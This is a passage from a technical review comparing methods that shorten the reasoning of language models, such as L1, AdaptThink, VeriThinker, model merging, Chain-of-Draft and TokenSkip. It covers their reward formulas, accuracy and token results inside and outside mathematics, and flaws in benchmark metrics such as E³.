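### How the five methods work

L1 trains a model to reason for a length that the user requests. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each training problem and used the reward

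reward = *C* − α × |target − *L*|

where *C* again marks correctness (1 or 0), *L* is the length in tokens and α is 0.0003. A correct answer of 1,500 tokens against a target of 1,000 earns 0.85. An answer of 500 tokens earns the same, so this version penalizes brevity as much as excess. A second version treats the target as a maximum. It gives a correct answer 0.5 + α × (target − *L*), kept between 0 and 1, so finishing 1,000 tokens under the limit earns 0.8.

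Aggarwal and Welleck trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 mathematics problems with target lengths of 100 to 4,000 tokens. They then tested it on GPQA, MMLU and questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Accuracy rose with the requested length, though less regularly on MMLU. It roughly matched the accuracy of a model trained under the same 4,000-token limit without length control. The length control carried over less well, with average length within about 3% of the target on mathematics but 20–40% off on the other tests.

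To teach a model when to skip its reasoning, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, scored each attempt as

score = *C* + δ × *S* − average accuracy of the original model on that question

where *S* is 1 if the model skips its reasoning and 0 if it doesn't, and δ is a bonus of 0.05. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time with reasoning and 87% without, skipping is worth 0.92 against 0.90, and training favours it. If skipping solves the problem only 80% of the time, it is worth 0.85 and training favours reasoning. The original model never skips, so Zhang and colleagues forced half of the training attempts to do so.

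The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on the same collection of 40,000 mathematics problems. Across three mathematics tests, it wrote 40.1% fewer tokens and gained 2.3 points. On MMLU, the study's only test outside mathematics, it wrote 31.9% fewer tokens and gained 0.2 points.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *VeriThinker*, argue that a model double-checks too often because it cannot identify when its work so far is correct. Using about 350,000 mathematics solutions, they fine-tuned models to respond to correct solutions with one fixed sentence and to incorrect ones with another. They did not train the models to write shorter solutions, yet on MATH500 the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model shrank from 3,791 tokens to 2,125, and accuracy rose by 0.8 points.

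Two further experiments support Chen and colleagues' explanation. Swapping the two responses still shortened the reasoning, but assigning them at random did not, so the model had to learn to tell good solutions from bad ones. The researchers also took 50 partial solutions that ended just before the model's first "Wait". After fine-tuning, the model was much less likely to continue with "Wait" when the work was correct, but slightly more likely to do so when the researchers had inserted an error such as 3 × 7 = 27. All this evidence comes from mathematics, and they make no claim about other tasks.

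Model merging needs no training problems at all. It blends the internal weights of a reasoning model with those of a related model that answers briefly. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) gives the general form:

merged weights = brief model's weights + λ × (reasoning model's weights − brief model's weights)

If a weight is 0.20 in the brief model and 0.60 in the reasoning model, a λ of 0.5 gives 0.40. A λ of 1 reproduces the reasoning model. Each layer can have its own λ.

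In *Unlocking Efficient Long-to-Short LLM Reasoning with Model Merging*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) merged DeepSeek-R1-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and roughly halved the length of answers at equal accuracy. The result seems to depend heavily on how the models are merged. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the weights of a similar pair of models as a comparison for AdaptThink, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 90.2% to 72.6%. Model size also matters. According to Zhu and Li, merged models with 1.5 billion parameters have difficulty learning long reasoning, and at 14 billion or more it is hard to shorten answers without losing accuracy.

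The fifth method appears in the results only as "SB-DS", which Aggarwal and colleagues do not define. It probably stands for ShorterBetter applied to a DeepSeek-distilled model, since they cite ShorterBetter among methods based on reinforcement learning. *ShorterBetter* (2025) describes sampling several answers to each problem and treating the length of the shortest correct one as the best length. It reports answers up to 80% shorter, both on the kinds of task used in training and on others.

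### Savings on easy questions

Aggarwal and colleagues tested four of the methods on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B ("R1-7B" below) and two on Qwen3-8B. The figures in brackets are changes from the unmodified model.

| Model | Thinking tokens, all easy questions | Thinking tokens, non-mathematical | Accuracy (%), all | Accuracy (%), non-mathematical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, unmodified | 1,172 | 562 | 91.5 | 85.1 |
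| VeriThinker | 689 (−41%) | 430 (−24%) | 91.9 | 85.9 |
| SB-DS | 110 (−91%) | 180 (−68%) | 82.2 | 83.6 |
| L1 | 1,037 (−12%) | 562 (0%) | 91.1 | 84.8 |
| AdaptThink | 211 (−82%) | 356 (−37%) | 90.8 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified | 1,588 | 854 | 98.1 | 96.3 |
| Model merging | 1,024 (−36%) | 553 (−35%) | 97.6 | 96.0 |
| L1 | 867 (−45%) | 560 (−34%) | 97.5 | 95.9 |

AdaptThink's token saving falls from 82% to 37% without the mathematics problems. The 82% includes the general questions, so the saving on easy mathematics alone must be even larger. The saving is smaller on general questions partly because R1-7B already writes less on them, which leaves less to cut. But AdaptThink uses 356 tokens on questions that Llama-4-Maverick answers reliably without a long chain of thought, so it still wastes many tokens.

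Zhang and colleagues' own MMLU test suggests that one cause is that their 7-billion-parameter model apparently learned to recognize easy mathematics much better than easy questions in general. It skipped its reasoning on 99.6% of GSM8K questions and 76.6% of MATH500 questions, but on only 16.4% of MMLU questions. The average token savings, 40.1% on mathematics and 31.9% on MMLU, partly hide this difference. The model saved 55% on GSM8K, but the mathematics average also includes AIME, where it rarely skipped its reasoning and saved only 17%.

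Model merging kept its saving almost unchanged, at 36% and 35%. This fits the fact that it involves no practice on mathematics problems.

SB-DS shortened reasoning the most, but it also reduced accuracy, mainly on easy mathematics. Its overall accuracy fell by 9.3 points, while its accuracy on general questions fell by only 1.5 points. L1 saved no tokens on general questions with R1-7B, but this counts less against it because it is designed to match a requested length rather than find the shortest adequate one.

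### Numbers and other cues for long reasoning

Aggarwal and colleagues also studied which easy questions make unmodified models overthink. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote about ten times as many thinking tokens on easy mathematics as on general questions. Among the general questions, models wrote substantially more when the answer was a number than when it was a multiple-choice option or a phrase. Most of these numerical questions asked for simple facts, and the longer reasoning did not significantly improve accuracy in four of the five models tested.

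They suggest that models have been trained on so much mathematics that numerals in a question trigger long reasoning, whether or not there is anything to calculate. The evidence is indirect because they compared different questions instead of adding or removing numerals in the same one. In a related experiment, the team added irrelevant options to multiple-choice questions, and five Qwen3 models wrote on average 42 more thinking tokens per extra option, although the questions had become no harder.

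If models estimate difficulty from such surface features, training on mathematics may not teach them to identify easy questions in other fields. Nearly all the mathematics problems used in training involve numbers or formulas, so the features that separate easy problems from hard ones may be missing from a history question.

Overthinking can also reduce accuracy. One model was given a question about which layer of the atmosphere protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Early on, it generated the fact that the ozone layer absorbs this radiation. It then went back and forth over whether the ozone layer counts as a separate layer, and answered "stratosphere", which was marked wrong.

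### Accuracy on hard tasks

The competition problems and the puzzles have equal weight in the hard half, so accuracy on the competition problems can be worked out from the two published scores:

mathematics accuracy = 2 × overall accuracy − puzzle accuracy

For unmodified R1-7B, this gives 2 × 23.6 − 15.2, or 32.0%. That is plausible, because Chen and colleagues measured 38.7% for the same model on AIME 2025, one of the two competitions. The values in the last column below are calculated this way, not published, and rounding could put them off by up to 0.15 points.

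| Model | Overall accuracy (%) | Puzzles (%) | Competition mathematics (%), derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, unmodified | 23.6 | 15.2 | 32.0 |
| VeriThinker | 19.4 | 8.7 | 30.1 |
| SB-DS | 14.5 | 10.8 | 18.2 |
| L1 | 21.8 | 17.6 | 26.0 |
| AdaptThink | 25.4 | 17.5 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified | 47.7 | 40.3 | 55.1 |
| Model merging | 46.5 | 35.1 | 57.9 |
| L1 | 34.6 | 29.5 | 39.7 |

(The changes that Aggarwal and colleagues publish, used below for the puzzles, sometimes differ by 0.1 from the differences between these rounded scores.)

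VeriThinker lost about 2 points on mathematics and 6.6 on the puzzles, more than two-fifths of the original model's puzzle score. Model merging gained nearly 3 points on mathematics but lost 5.2 on the puzzles. Judged on mathematics alone, merging would have looked like an improvement and VeriThinker nearly harmless. The derived mathematics figures come from only 60 problems, so the small changes there may be due to chance.

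VeriThinker's loss is probably related to how it shortens reasoning. On MATH500, Chen and colleagues found that it cut 41% of the tokens on questions the model got right but only 8% on those it got wrong, as expected if the model can detect its own errors. On the puzzles, the model was wrong more than 90% of the time, yet its average output fell from 17,967 tokens to 2,070. The error detection it learned from mathematics solutions does not seem to have carried over to mazes and chessboards. Drift from supervised fine-tuning may also have contributed to the loss.

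The exact size of that drop in token use is uncertain because the published lengths for hard tasks are inconsistent. For example, Qwen3-8B's average is 13,858 tokens in one set of results and exactly twice that in another. For the same reason, lengths on competition mathematics cannot be derived the way accuracy can.

Model merging's loss of accuracy on the puzzles is harder to explain, because merging uses no training problems that could favour mathematics. A bias towards mathematics could have come from the choice of the brief model or from tuning λ on mathematics tests. Wu and colleagues, for instance, used a brief model that specializes in mathematics.

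The other methods do not follow the same pattern. SB-DS lost about 14 points on mathematics and 4.5 on the puzzles, and L1 on Qwen3-8B lost about 15 on mathematics and 10.9 on the puzzles. A mathematics test would have revealed both losses and overstated their size on the puzzles. These results do not support a general rule that methods developed on mathematics do more harm outside it.

L1 also had opposite effects on the two models' accuracy. On the puzzles, it raised R1-7B's accuracy by 2.3 points and cut Qwen3-8B's from 40.3% to 29.5%, while shortening the output of both by 70% or more. Long reasoning helped Qwen3-8B much more than R1-7B, which solved fewer than one in six puzzles with it. R1-7B may often have kept reasoning without reaching an answer, in which case a limit would help. Its gain was only about 13 of the 550 puzzles, though.

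Some of L1's losses may come from the requested length rather than a failure to carry over. The L1 models wrote roughly 3,500 to 5,800 tokens per puzzle, and Aggarwal and Welleck found that accuracy rises with the limit. A higher limit might have recovered part of the loss on Qwen3-8B, but it would have saved fewer tokens.

AdaptThink's accuracy rose by 2.3 points on the puzzles and about 1 point on mathematics, but its output on the puzzles was only 4% shorter. A small saving there is roughly what its design should produce, because it is meant to keep reasoning on hard problems. Its accuracy carried over to both kinds of non-mathematical task, but its saving carried over only to the easy questions.

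### The combined score and simpler alternatives

Leaving out mathematics changes the ranking of the methods on the combined score.

| Model | Easy score, all | Easy score, non-mathematical | F1, all | F1, non-mathematical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, unmodified | 25.4 | 44.9 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| VeriThinker | 46.2 | 61.5 | 27.4 | 15.2 |
| SB-DS | 73.9 | 70.5 | 24.3 | 18.7 |
| L1 | 19.9 | 39.1 | 20.8 | 24.3 |
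| AdaptThink | 77.2 | 61.4 | 38.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified | 16.3 | 30.5 | 24.3 | 34.7 |
| Model merging | 32.4 | 50.9 | 38.2 | 41.6 |
| L1 | 24.2 | 42.5 | 28.5 | 34.8 |

On the full benchmark, VeriThinker improves R1-7B and L1 makes it worse. When mathematics is excluded, VeriThinker has the lowest score of the four methods and L1 is slightly better than the unmodified model. AdaptThink and model merging improve R1-7B in both cases, but without mathematics AdaptThink's gain shrinks from 13.8 to 4.5 and merging's from 13.9 to 6.9.

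L1's easy score on general questions fell from 44.9 to 39.1 even though the average number of thinking tokens stayed at 562, probably because L1 makes lengths more uniform. If all answers are correct, a model that uses 100 tokens on half of its questions and 1,500 on the other half scores 0.9 on the first half and 0 on the second, for an average of 0.45. A model that always uses 800 tokens has the same average length but scores only 0.2.

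Aggarwal and colleagues also tried methods that don't change the model. Instructing Qwen3 models not to overthink cut their thinking tokens on easy questions by 23% on average without lowering accuracy on those questions, but it lowered accuracy on hard tasks by 1.1 points. With Qwen3-8B, a prompt variant labelled "Only Answer" raised F1 from 24.3 to 36.8, nearly as high as model merging did, without lowering accuracy on the hard half.

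A router raised Qwen3-8B's F1 even more, to 49.1. The router is a separate model that labels each question as simple or complex, so that long reasoning can be switched off for the simple ones. But accuracy on hard tasks fell from 47.7% to 43.8% because it sent some hard problems to the quick mode. A perfect router would have reached an F1 of 63.7. These results cover only the full benchmark, so it is unknown whether prompts and routers keep their advantage when mathematics is excluded.

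All the modified models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models already balanced the easy and hard halves better in 2025. OpenAI's o3, without any of these methods, had the highest F1 of the 33 models tested, at 71.1. It used 235 thinking tokens per easy question and solved 65.0% of the hard half. Such methods offer less benefit to a larger model that wastes less reasoning, and they may do more harm to its performance on hard tasks.

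## A benchmark where shortening hurt mathematics more than commonsense

In *EffiReason-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that shorter reasoning reduced accuracy far more in mathematics than on commonsense questions or short logic passages. In Aggarwal and colleagues' retest, by contrast, VeriThinker and model merging did more harm on puzzles than on competition mathematics.

The benchmark compared six ways of shortening reasoning with an ordinary chain of thought. It used GSM8K and MATH500 to test mathematics, CommonsenseQA to test commonsense and LogiQA to test logic. The models were three sizes of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and three of Llama (1, 8 and 70 billion), none of which is a reasoning model. With an ordinary chain of thought, they averaged about 200 to 740 tokens per answer, compared with about 4,000 on MATH500 for the reasoning model R1-7B, so there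 was much less surplus text to cut.

### The six methods

In Chain-of-Draft prompting (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), the prompt tells the model to think step by step but use at most five words per step, and includes a few examples written by hand. If the question is how many lollipops Jason gave away when he had 20 and has 12 left, the whole draft is "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8".

*Sketch-of-Thought* (Aytes, Baek and Hwang, 2025) also uses prompting, but the style of shorthand depends on the question. A small router model, trained for this task, chooses among three styles. One links ideas with arrows, so the reasoning for a question about Seoul's currency becomes "Seoul → South Korea → Won". Another uses equations, and the third uses specialist abbreviations, such as those physicians use.

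Ning, Lin and colleagues (2023) designed *Skeleton-of-Thought* to reduce waiting time, not tokens. The model writes an outline and then expands all its points at the same time. With most models, the answers were one to two times as long as normal ones. The researchers warn that the method does not suit mathematics, where later steps need the details of earlier ones.

In *Soft Thinking*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) feed the model a weighted average of the likely tokens after each step, instead of the single token it would normally pick. If the model gives one word a 60% chance and another 40%, the next input is 0.6 times the first word's internal vector plus 0.4 times the second's. Reasoning stops once the model has been confident for a set number of steps in a row. The average is meant to keep several lines of reasoning open, but *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) reports that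 models mostly follow the most likely token anyway.

O1-Pruner and TokenSkip involve further training. For O1-Pruner, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025) use the reward

reward = (original average length / *L*) − 1 + λ × (*C* − original average accuracy)

where *L* and *C* are again length and correctness, and λ is 2. Both averages come from the untrained model's attempts at the same problem. If those attempts average 1,000 tokens and 75% are correct, a correct answer in 500 tokens earns 1.5, a correct one in 1,000 tokens earns 0.5, and a wrong one in 500 tokens earns −0.5. Luo and colleagues designed the method for reasoning models, trained on 5,000 mathematics problems and tested only on mathematics. Their 7-billion-parameter model's answers became 41% shorter, and its accuracy rose by 3.4 points.

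*TokenSkip* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on shortened versions of its own correct solutions. A small language model rates the importance of every token, and the method deletes the least important ones. This tends to remove connecting words such as "so" and "since" and keep numbers and equations. Users can set the share of tokens to keep.

### What the benchmark tests

Huang and colleagues say only that they trained models "on the full training set". They probably trained a separate version of each model for each test, as Xia and colleagues did for GSM8K and MATH. With TokenSkip, Llama 1B rose from 18.5% to 53.3% on CommonsenseQA, which also suggests that it had trained on that kind of question. Even if they had pooled the training sets, no model would have trained on mathematics alone. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method works in each field, but not whether a model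 that learned to be brief on mathematics stays accurate elsewhere.

The results for Qwen 7B show the main contrast. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, followed by the average number of tokens written.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 90.6 (293) | 75.0 (579) | 80.0 (286) | 51.9 (472) |
| Chain-of-Draft | 64.8 (46) | 14.8 (145) | 82.5 (8) | 49.8 (27) |
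| Sketch-of-Thought | 72.0 (104) | 56.8 (329) | 78.4 (16) | 53.5 (84) |
| O1-Pruner | 79.2 (206) | 59.2 (455) | 78.7 (118) | 51.9 (417) |
| Soft Thinking | 90.7 (287) | 75.4 (613) | 80.0 (274) | 55.2 (476) |
| Skeleton-of-Thought | 70.1 (110) | 46.2 (158) | 72.4 (48) | 46.5 (91) |
| TokenSkip | 88.6 (215) | 40.8 (314) | 79.3 (210) | 51.6 (365) |

Chain-of-Draft lost 60 points on MATH500 and gained 2.5 on CommonsenseQA, even though it cut a larger share of tokens on CommonsenseQA (97%, against 75%). Its average loss across all six models was 27 points on MATH500, 16 on GSM8K, 4 on LogiQA and 3.5 on CommonsenseQA. Huang and colleagues describe logic as much more sensitive to compression than commonsense. Chain-of-Draft's 10-point loss on LogiQA with Llama 70B supports this, but its average loss on LogiQA was much closer to that on CommonsenseQA than to that on either mathematics test.

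TokenSkip's results on MATH500 and LogiQA are harder to compare because it shortened the outputs by different amounts. On Qwen 7B, it removed 46% of the tokens on MATH500 but only 23% on LogiQA, which may account for some of the 34-point difference in accuracy loss. All three Qwen models fell from 75–81% accuracy on MATH500 to 41–44%, using about 315 tokens. Llama 1B and 8B improved by 13 to 15 points on the same benchmark. Huang and colleagues conclude that TokenSkip's way of choosing tokens suits Llama's internal reasoning but not Qwen's.

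Another possible explanation is a fault common to the Qwen runs, such as a tight output limit. Such a limit mattered in Xia and colleagues' tests on MATH500. They lowered the limit in proportion to the requested length, and Llama 8B fell from 48.6% to 40.2% when asked to keep half its tokens. When they restored the full limit, versions that kept 70–90% of their tokens beat the original model by 1.3 to 2.6 points.

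O1-Pruner lost 16 points on MATH500, even though Luo and colleagues designed it for mathematics. They had used it to remove surplus text from the output of reasoning models, and Qwen 7B probably produced little of it. Soft Thinking kept its accuracy on all four tests but saved almost nothing on Qwen 7B, so there was little efficiency gain to carry over to other tasks.

### Why commonsense questions tolerate cuts

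Huang and colleagues required every response to end with a line that begins "Final Answer:". On CommonsenseQA, Qwen 7B with Chain-of-Draft used eight tokens, which leaves room for little more than that line, so the model was mostly answering without written reasoning. It did slightly better this way than with 286 tokens of reasoning.

The benchmark result agrees with earlier work on which tasks benefit from a chain of thought. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) surveyed published results, ran new tests of 14 models on 20 data sets, and found that a chain of thought brought large gains mainly on mathematics and other symbolic tasks. On MMLU, direct answers were almost as accurate as reasoned ones unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Much of the benefit came from carrying out symbolic steps, such as calculations, one at a time. Most people likewise need paper to multiply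 two long numbers, but not to remember that milk goes in the refrigerator.

Within mathematics, any shortening below a certain length removes useful reasoning. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained the same model, Gemma-3 4B, on GSM8K solutions written in different styles.

| Style of training solution | Average tokens | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
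|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 9 | 14.9 |
| Answer with filler text | 23 | 16.5 |
| Very short, mostly equations | 43 | 44.6 |
| One or two sentences | 94 | 59.0 |
| Unrestricted, from Gemma-3 27B | 222 | 67.5 |
| Unrestricted, from Gemini 2.5 Flash | 651 | 66.7 |

Filler text added almost nothing to accuracy, so the extra tokens help because of their content. Accuracy also stopped rising at around 200 tokens, and solutions three times as long were no more accurate. The ordinary answers in *EffiReason-Bench* average 227 to 293 tokens on GSM8K, close to the length at which cuts start to reduce accuracy.

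This may explain why the benchmark's results differ from Aggarwal and colleagues'. Their reasoning models wrote far more than easy mathematics required, so AdaptThink could remove most of their reasoning without much harm. Huang and colleagues' models had no such excess in mathematics, but nearly all their reasoning on commonsense questions was unnecessary. Whether mathematics or commonsense tolerates more shortening seems to depend on how much unnecessary reasoning each model writes on each task.

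Other logic tasks may not tolerate shortening as well as LogiQA does. *To CoT or not to CoT?* lists logic among the tasks where written reasoning helps. A model can often answer LogiQA's four-option questions without writing down intermediate results, whereas a Zebra Puzzle requires the solver to keep track of many facts, much as a calculation does.

### Chain-of-Draft on other tasks

The 60-point loss on MATH500 probably overstates the harm that Chain-of-Draft does when used as intended. In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues gave the models no examples, and Xu and colleagues had already found that the method works worse without them. It lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's GSM8K score from 95.8% to 91.4% with examples and from 90.4% to 65.5% without them. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because models have seen few such drafts in training. Models with 3 billion parameters or fewer lost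 8 to 27 points even with examples.

Aytes and colleagues tested Chain-of-Draft with examples on seven models and 15 data sets to compare it with their own method. The table shows average accuracy as a percentage.

| Field | Chain of thought | Chain-of-Draft | Sketch-of-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80.0 | 69.2 | 78.0 |
| Commonsense | 88.5 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| Logic | 64.7 | 63.8 | 62.8 |
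| Combining facts from several texts | 77.9 | 78.3 | 80.5 |
| Science | 89.8 | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| Medicine | 67.7 | 61.1 | 66.4 |

Chain-of-Draft again lost the most in mathematics, though much less than in *EffiReason-Bench*. Its largest single loss, however, was in medicine, where GPT-4o fell from 75.2% to 46.3%. Sketch-of-Thought lost only 2 points in mathematics, and almost none with Qwen 7B. Huang and colleagues measured losses of about 18 points with that model on both of their mathematics tests. The examples in the prompt and the harder problems in MATH500 may each explain part of the gap.

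Shortening also hurt mathematics most in a test on questions about images. *SketchThinker-R1* (2026) reports that Chain-of-Draft lowered a 7-billion-parameter vision model's score by 4.2 points on MathVision (mathematics), 2.3 on PhyX (physics), 1.0 on MMMU (college subjects) and 0.5 on VisuLogic (visual logic). The VisuLogic drop means little, because the model scored only 25.6% there without Chain-of-Draft, about what guessing among four options would give.

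*Chain of Draft for Software Engineering* (Yang, 2025) tested Chain-of-Draft on 300 real bug reports and feature requests from SWE-bench Lite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 658 tokens per task with Chain-of-Draft, 55% of the 1,188 it wrote with an ordinary chain of thought. Yang contrasts this with the 7.6% that Xu and colleagues reported and attributes that figure to mathematics, but it comes from questions about sports, where Claude's output fell from 189 tokens to 14. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, Chain-of-Draft used about 21% of the usual tokens.

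The comparison also has to allow for the code itself, which every method has to write. When the model answered directly, it wrote 277 tokens. If the code is about that long in every case, the reasoning shrank from 911 tokens to 381. The saving therefore carried over to software, but it was smaller, at 58% compared with 79% on GSM8K.

It is less certain whether the accuracy carried over. A language model rated about 50 of the patches for quality and gave Chain-of-Draft 8.2 out of 10, compared with 8.7 for the full chain of thought and 6.5 for direct answers. SWE-bench includes tests that show whether a patch fixes the problem, and pass rates on those tests would have been much better evidence than these ratings.

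### Mathematics examples in the prompt

Huang and colleagues ran one experiment that did test transfer from mathematics. They put 1, 4, 8 or 12 worked examples from MATH500 in the prompt and asked questions from the other three tests. They also did the reverse with examples from LogiQA. They left out TokenSkip and O1-Pruner, which had not learned useful patterns from so few examples.

Ordinary chain of thought was the most stable when the examples came from another field. Skeleton-of-Thought often did poorly with one example and improved with more, including when the examples were mathematics and the questions commonsense. Chain-of-Draft had low accuracy in most of these combinations. Sketch-of-Thought's accuracy on commonsense questions fell sharply as the number of mathematics examples increased.

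But every method received identical examples, which showed full reasoning in numbered steps. A model using Chain-of-Draft was therefore told to keep its steps to five words but shown examples with longer ones. This conflict could explain why extra examples helped Chain-of-Draft so little even within one field, although Xu and colleagues had found examples in the right style essential. The experiment tests how well each prompt works with unsuitable examples, which is quite different from testing whether an efficiency gain developed on mathematics carries over to other tasks.

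### The E³ score

To combine accuracy and length in one number, Huang and colleagues propose the Efficiency–Effectiveness Equilibrium Score, or E³. Let *A*₀ and *T*₀ be accuracy and average tokens with an ordinary chain of thought, and *A* and *T* the same figures with the method. The score uses two ratios:

accuracy ratio = [*A* / (1 − *A*)] / [*A*₀ / (1 − *A*₀)]

token ratio = *T*₀ / *T*

The accuracy ratio compares the odds of a correct answer. A rise from 90% to 95% more than doubles the odds, so the score gives extra credit for gains near the top. The default version is a weighted harmonic mean:

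E³ = 1 / [*A*₀ / accuracy ratio + (1 − *A*₀) / token ratio]

The original model has an E³ score of 1, and a higher score is supposed to mean a better balance between accuracy and token savings. Like F1, E³ should stay close to the lower of its two inputs, so that a large token saving cannot make up for a collapse in accuracy. Two Chain-of-Draft results show that it does this on MATH500 but not on LogiQA.

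| | Qwen 7B on MATH500 | Llama 1B on LogiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.0% → 14.8% | 14.3% → 8.6% |
| Tokens | 579 → 145 | 461 → 106 |
| Accuracy ratio | 0.058 | 0.564 |
| Token ratio | 3.98 | 4.35 |
| Weight on accuracy (*A*₀) | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| E³ | 0.08 | 2.22 |

With Chain-of-Draft on LogiQA, Llama 1B lost two-fifths of its correct answers, yet its E³ score more than doubled. That was the highest score of any method for that model, ahead of TokenSkip (1.81), which raised accuracy to 27.2%. This happened because E³ weights accuracy by the original model's accuracy, so for a weak model nearly all the weight falls on tokens. With the token saving from Chain-of-Draft, Llama 1B's accuracy could have dropped to about 3% before the score fell below 1. On MATH500, Chain-of-Draft reduced the model's accuracy from 13.0% to 2.8%, and the score was still 1.02.

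An older score from Luo and colleagues would have revealed the problem. When accuracy falls, the score is the relative token saving minus five times the relative loss of accuracy. For Llama 1B on LogiQA, that is 0.77 − 5 × 0.40, or about −1.2. Huang and colleagues fairly object that the score's weights are arbitrary, but its fixed penalty does not vanish when the original model is weak.

### Baselines below chance

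Llama 1B's original 14.3% on LogiQA is suspect, because guessing would give 25%. Like Qwen3-14B-Base on ACPBench, it probably often failed to finish or to give its answer in the required form. Training on LogiQA could teach it that form without making it better at logic. TokenSkip's 27.2% and O1-Pruner's 24.3% are much higher than the original score but only about what guessing would achieve.

Llama 8B's baseline also seems too low. Huang and colleagues measured 33.2% on MATH500 with an ordinary chain of thought, while Xia and colleagues measured 48.6% for what appears to be the same model. TokenSkip's 46.0% and Soft Thinking's 48.0% are well above the first figure but below the second. Soft Thinking involves no training, and Zhang, He and colleagues reported average gains of at most 2.5 points from it, so its 15-point gain here is more likely due to a fault in the baseline.

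For the trained methods, a fairer comparison would be a model trained on the same problems with full-length solutions. Without one, Huang and colleagues cannot separate the effect of shorter reasoning from the effect of practice on the kind of question in the test. The contrast between mathematics and commonsense is just as clear in the Qwen models, which started at 75% or higher on both MATH500 and CommonsenseQA, so it does not depend on the weak baselines.

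## A method trained only on mathematics that shortened other tasks too

*EffiReason-Bench* left open whether a model that learns to be brief on mathematics stays accurate on other tasks. Li, Duo and colleagues at Xiaomi and Peking University (2026) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*. They trained a model to reason more briefly using only mathematics problems, then tested it on science, general knowledge, instruction following, code and logic. Its answers became 22–35% shorter on all five, while accuracy changed by −1.3 to +3.7 points.

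The model was MiMo-7B-RL, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from Xiaomi that is strong at mathematics but writes long chains of thought. The training set contained 113,000 mathematics problems.

### How the penalty works

The model attempts each problem eight times. If any attempt is wrong, correct attempts earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and length has no effect. Length counts only when all eight attempts are correct, a condition that Li and colleagues call the mastery gate. The reward is then

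reward = 1 − (*L* − median) / (maximum − median)

for attempts longer than the median, and 1 for the rest. The median and maximum are those of the eight lengths. *L* includes the final answer as well as the chain of thought, so the model cannot avoid the penalty by moving its reasoning into the answer.

Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are correct and have the lengths below. The median is 4,000 tokens and the maximum is 8,000.

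| Tokens | Penalty | Reward | Reward minus the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 1 | +0.225 |
| 2,800 | 0 | 1 | +0.225 |
| 3,200 | 0 | 1 | +0.225 |
| 3,800 | 0 | 1 | +0.225 |
| 4,200 | 0.05 | 0.95 | +0.175 |
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.025 |
| 6,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.275 |
| 8,000 | 1 | 0 | −0.775 |

Training makes attempts above the group's average reward more likely and those below it less likely. Here it discourages the three longest attempts, even though they are correct. It does not favour the 2,000-token attempt over the 3,800-token one, which limits the incentive to be extremely brief. If the 2,000-token attempt had been wrong, the gate would have stayed closed and the 8,000-token attempt would have earned the full reward.

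The median comes from the model's latest attempts, so it falls as those attempts get shorter, and the formula sets no minimum. Li and colleagues therefore stop compressing when accuracy starts a sustained decline. They then resume training for accuracy without the length penalty.

In the main experiment, about 10% of the 256 problems in each batch were ones the model had already mastered, and the rest were used for ordinary training. That proportion probably controls the pressure to shorten more than the size of the penalty does, because the team's training algorithm, DAPO, rescales rewards in a way that Arora and Zanette found cancels the effect of a penalty's size.

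### Comparison with uniform penalties and hard limits

Li and colleagues compared their method with two length penalties, each with a fixed starting length for all problems. One started at 26,000 tokens, which affected the longest 20% of attempts, and the other at 18,000, which affected the longest 40%. Both penalties shortened answers more slowly than their method and gave a worse tradeoff between length and accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025.

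In a third comparison, Li and colleagues kept the gate but cut attempts off at the target length instead of penalizing them gradually. Training became unstable, accuracy collapsed and answers grew longer on average, many with meaningless repetition. They conclude that compression has to be gradual.

*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained R1-7B with a hard limit of 4,000 tokens, giving zero reward to any longer response. Average length across five mathematics tests fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and accuracy rose on all five. The paper attributes earlier failures of hard limits to the training algorithm, and it changed three parts of that algorithm. It rescaled rewards across the whole batch instead of within each problem, allowed larger updates for unlikely words such as "Wait", and dropped problems on which all attempts earned the reward or none did.

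The last change conflicts with the approach of Li and colleagues, who apply their penalty only to problems that the model always solves. Liu, Dong and colleagues drop problems that the model always solves within the limit, because they found that too many of them made answers needlessly short. Both approaches worked on mathematics, so the choice of penalty may matter less than how well the rest of the training suits it.

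The cost of compression rose as training continued.

| Training step | Reduction in length | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 18.8% | 0.3 |
| 260 | 28.4% | 1.5 |
| 330 | 34.2% | 2.5 |
| 385 | 37.5% | 2.7 |

The first half of the reduction lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, and the second half lowered it by 2.4. A developer who wants to keep nearly all of the accuracy would have to stop at a reduction of about a fifth.

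### Results outside mathematics

For the tests in other fields, Li and colleagues used a version of the model that had lost 3 points on AIME.

| Test | Field | Change in length | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Mathematics | −31.7% | −1.7 |
| MATH500 | Mathematics | −41.6% | −0.8 |
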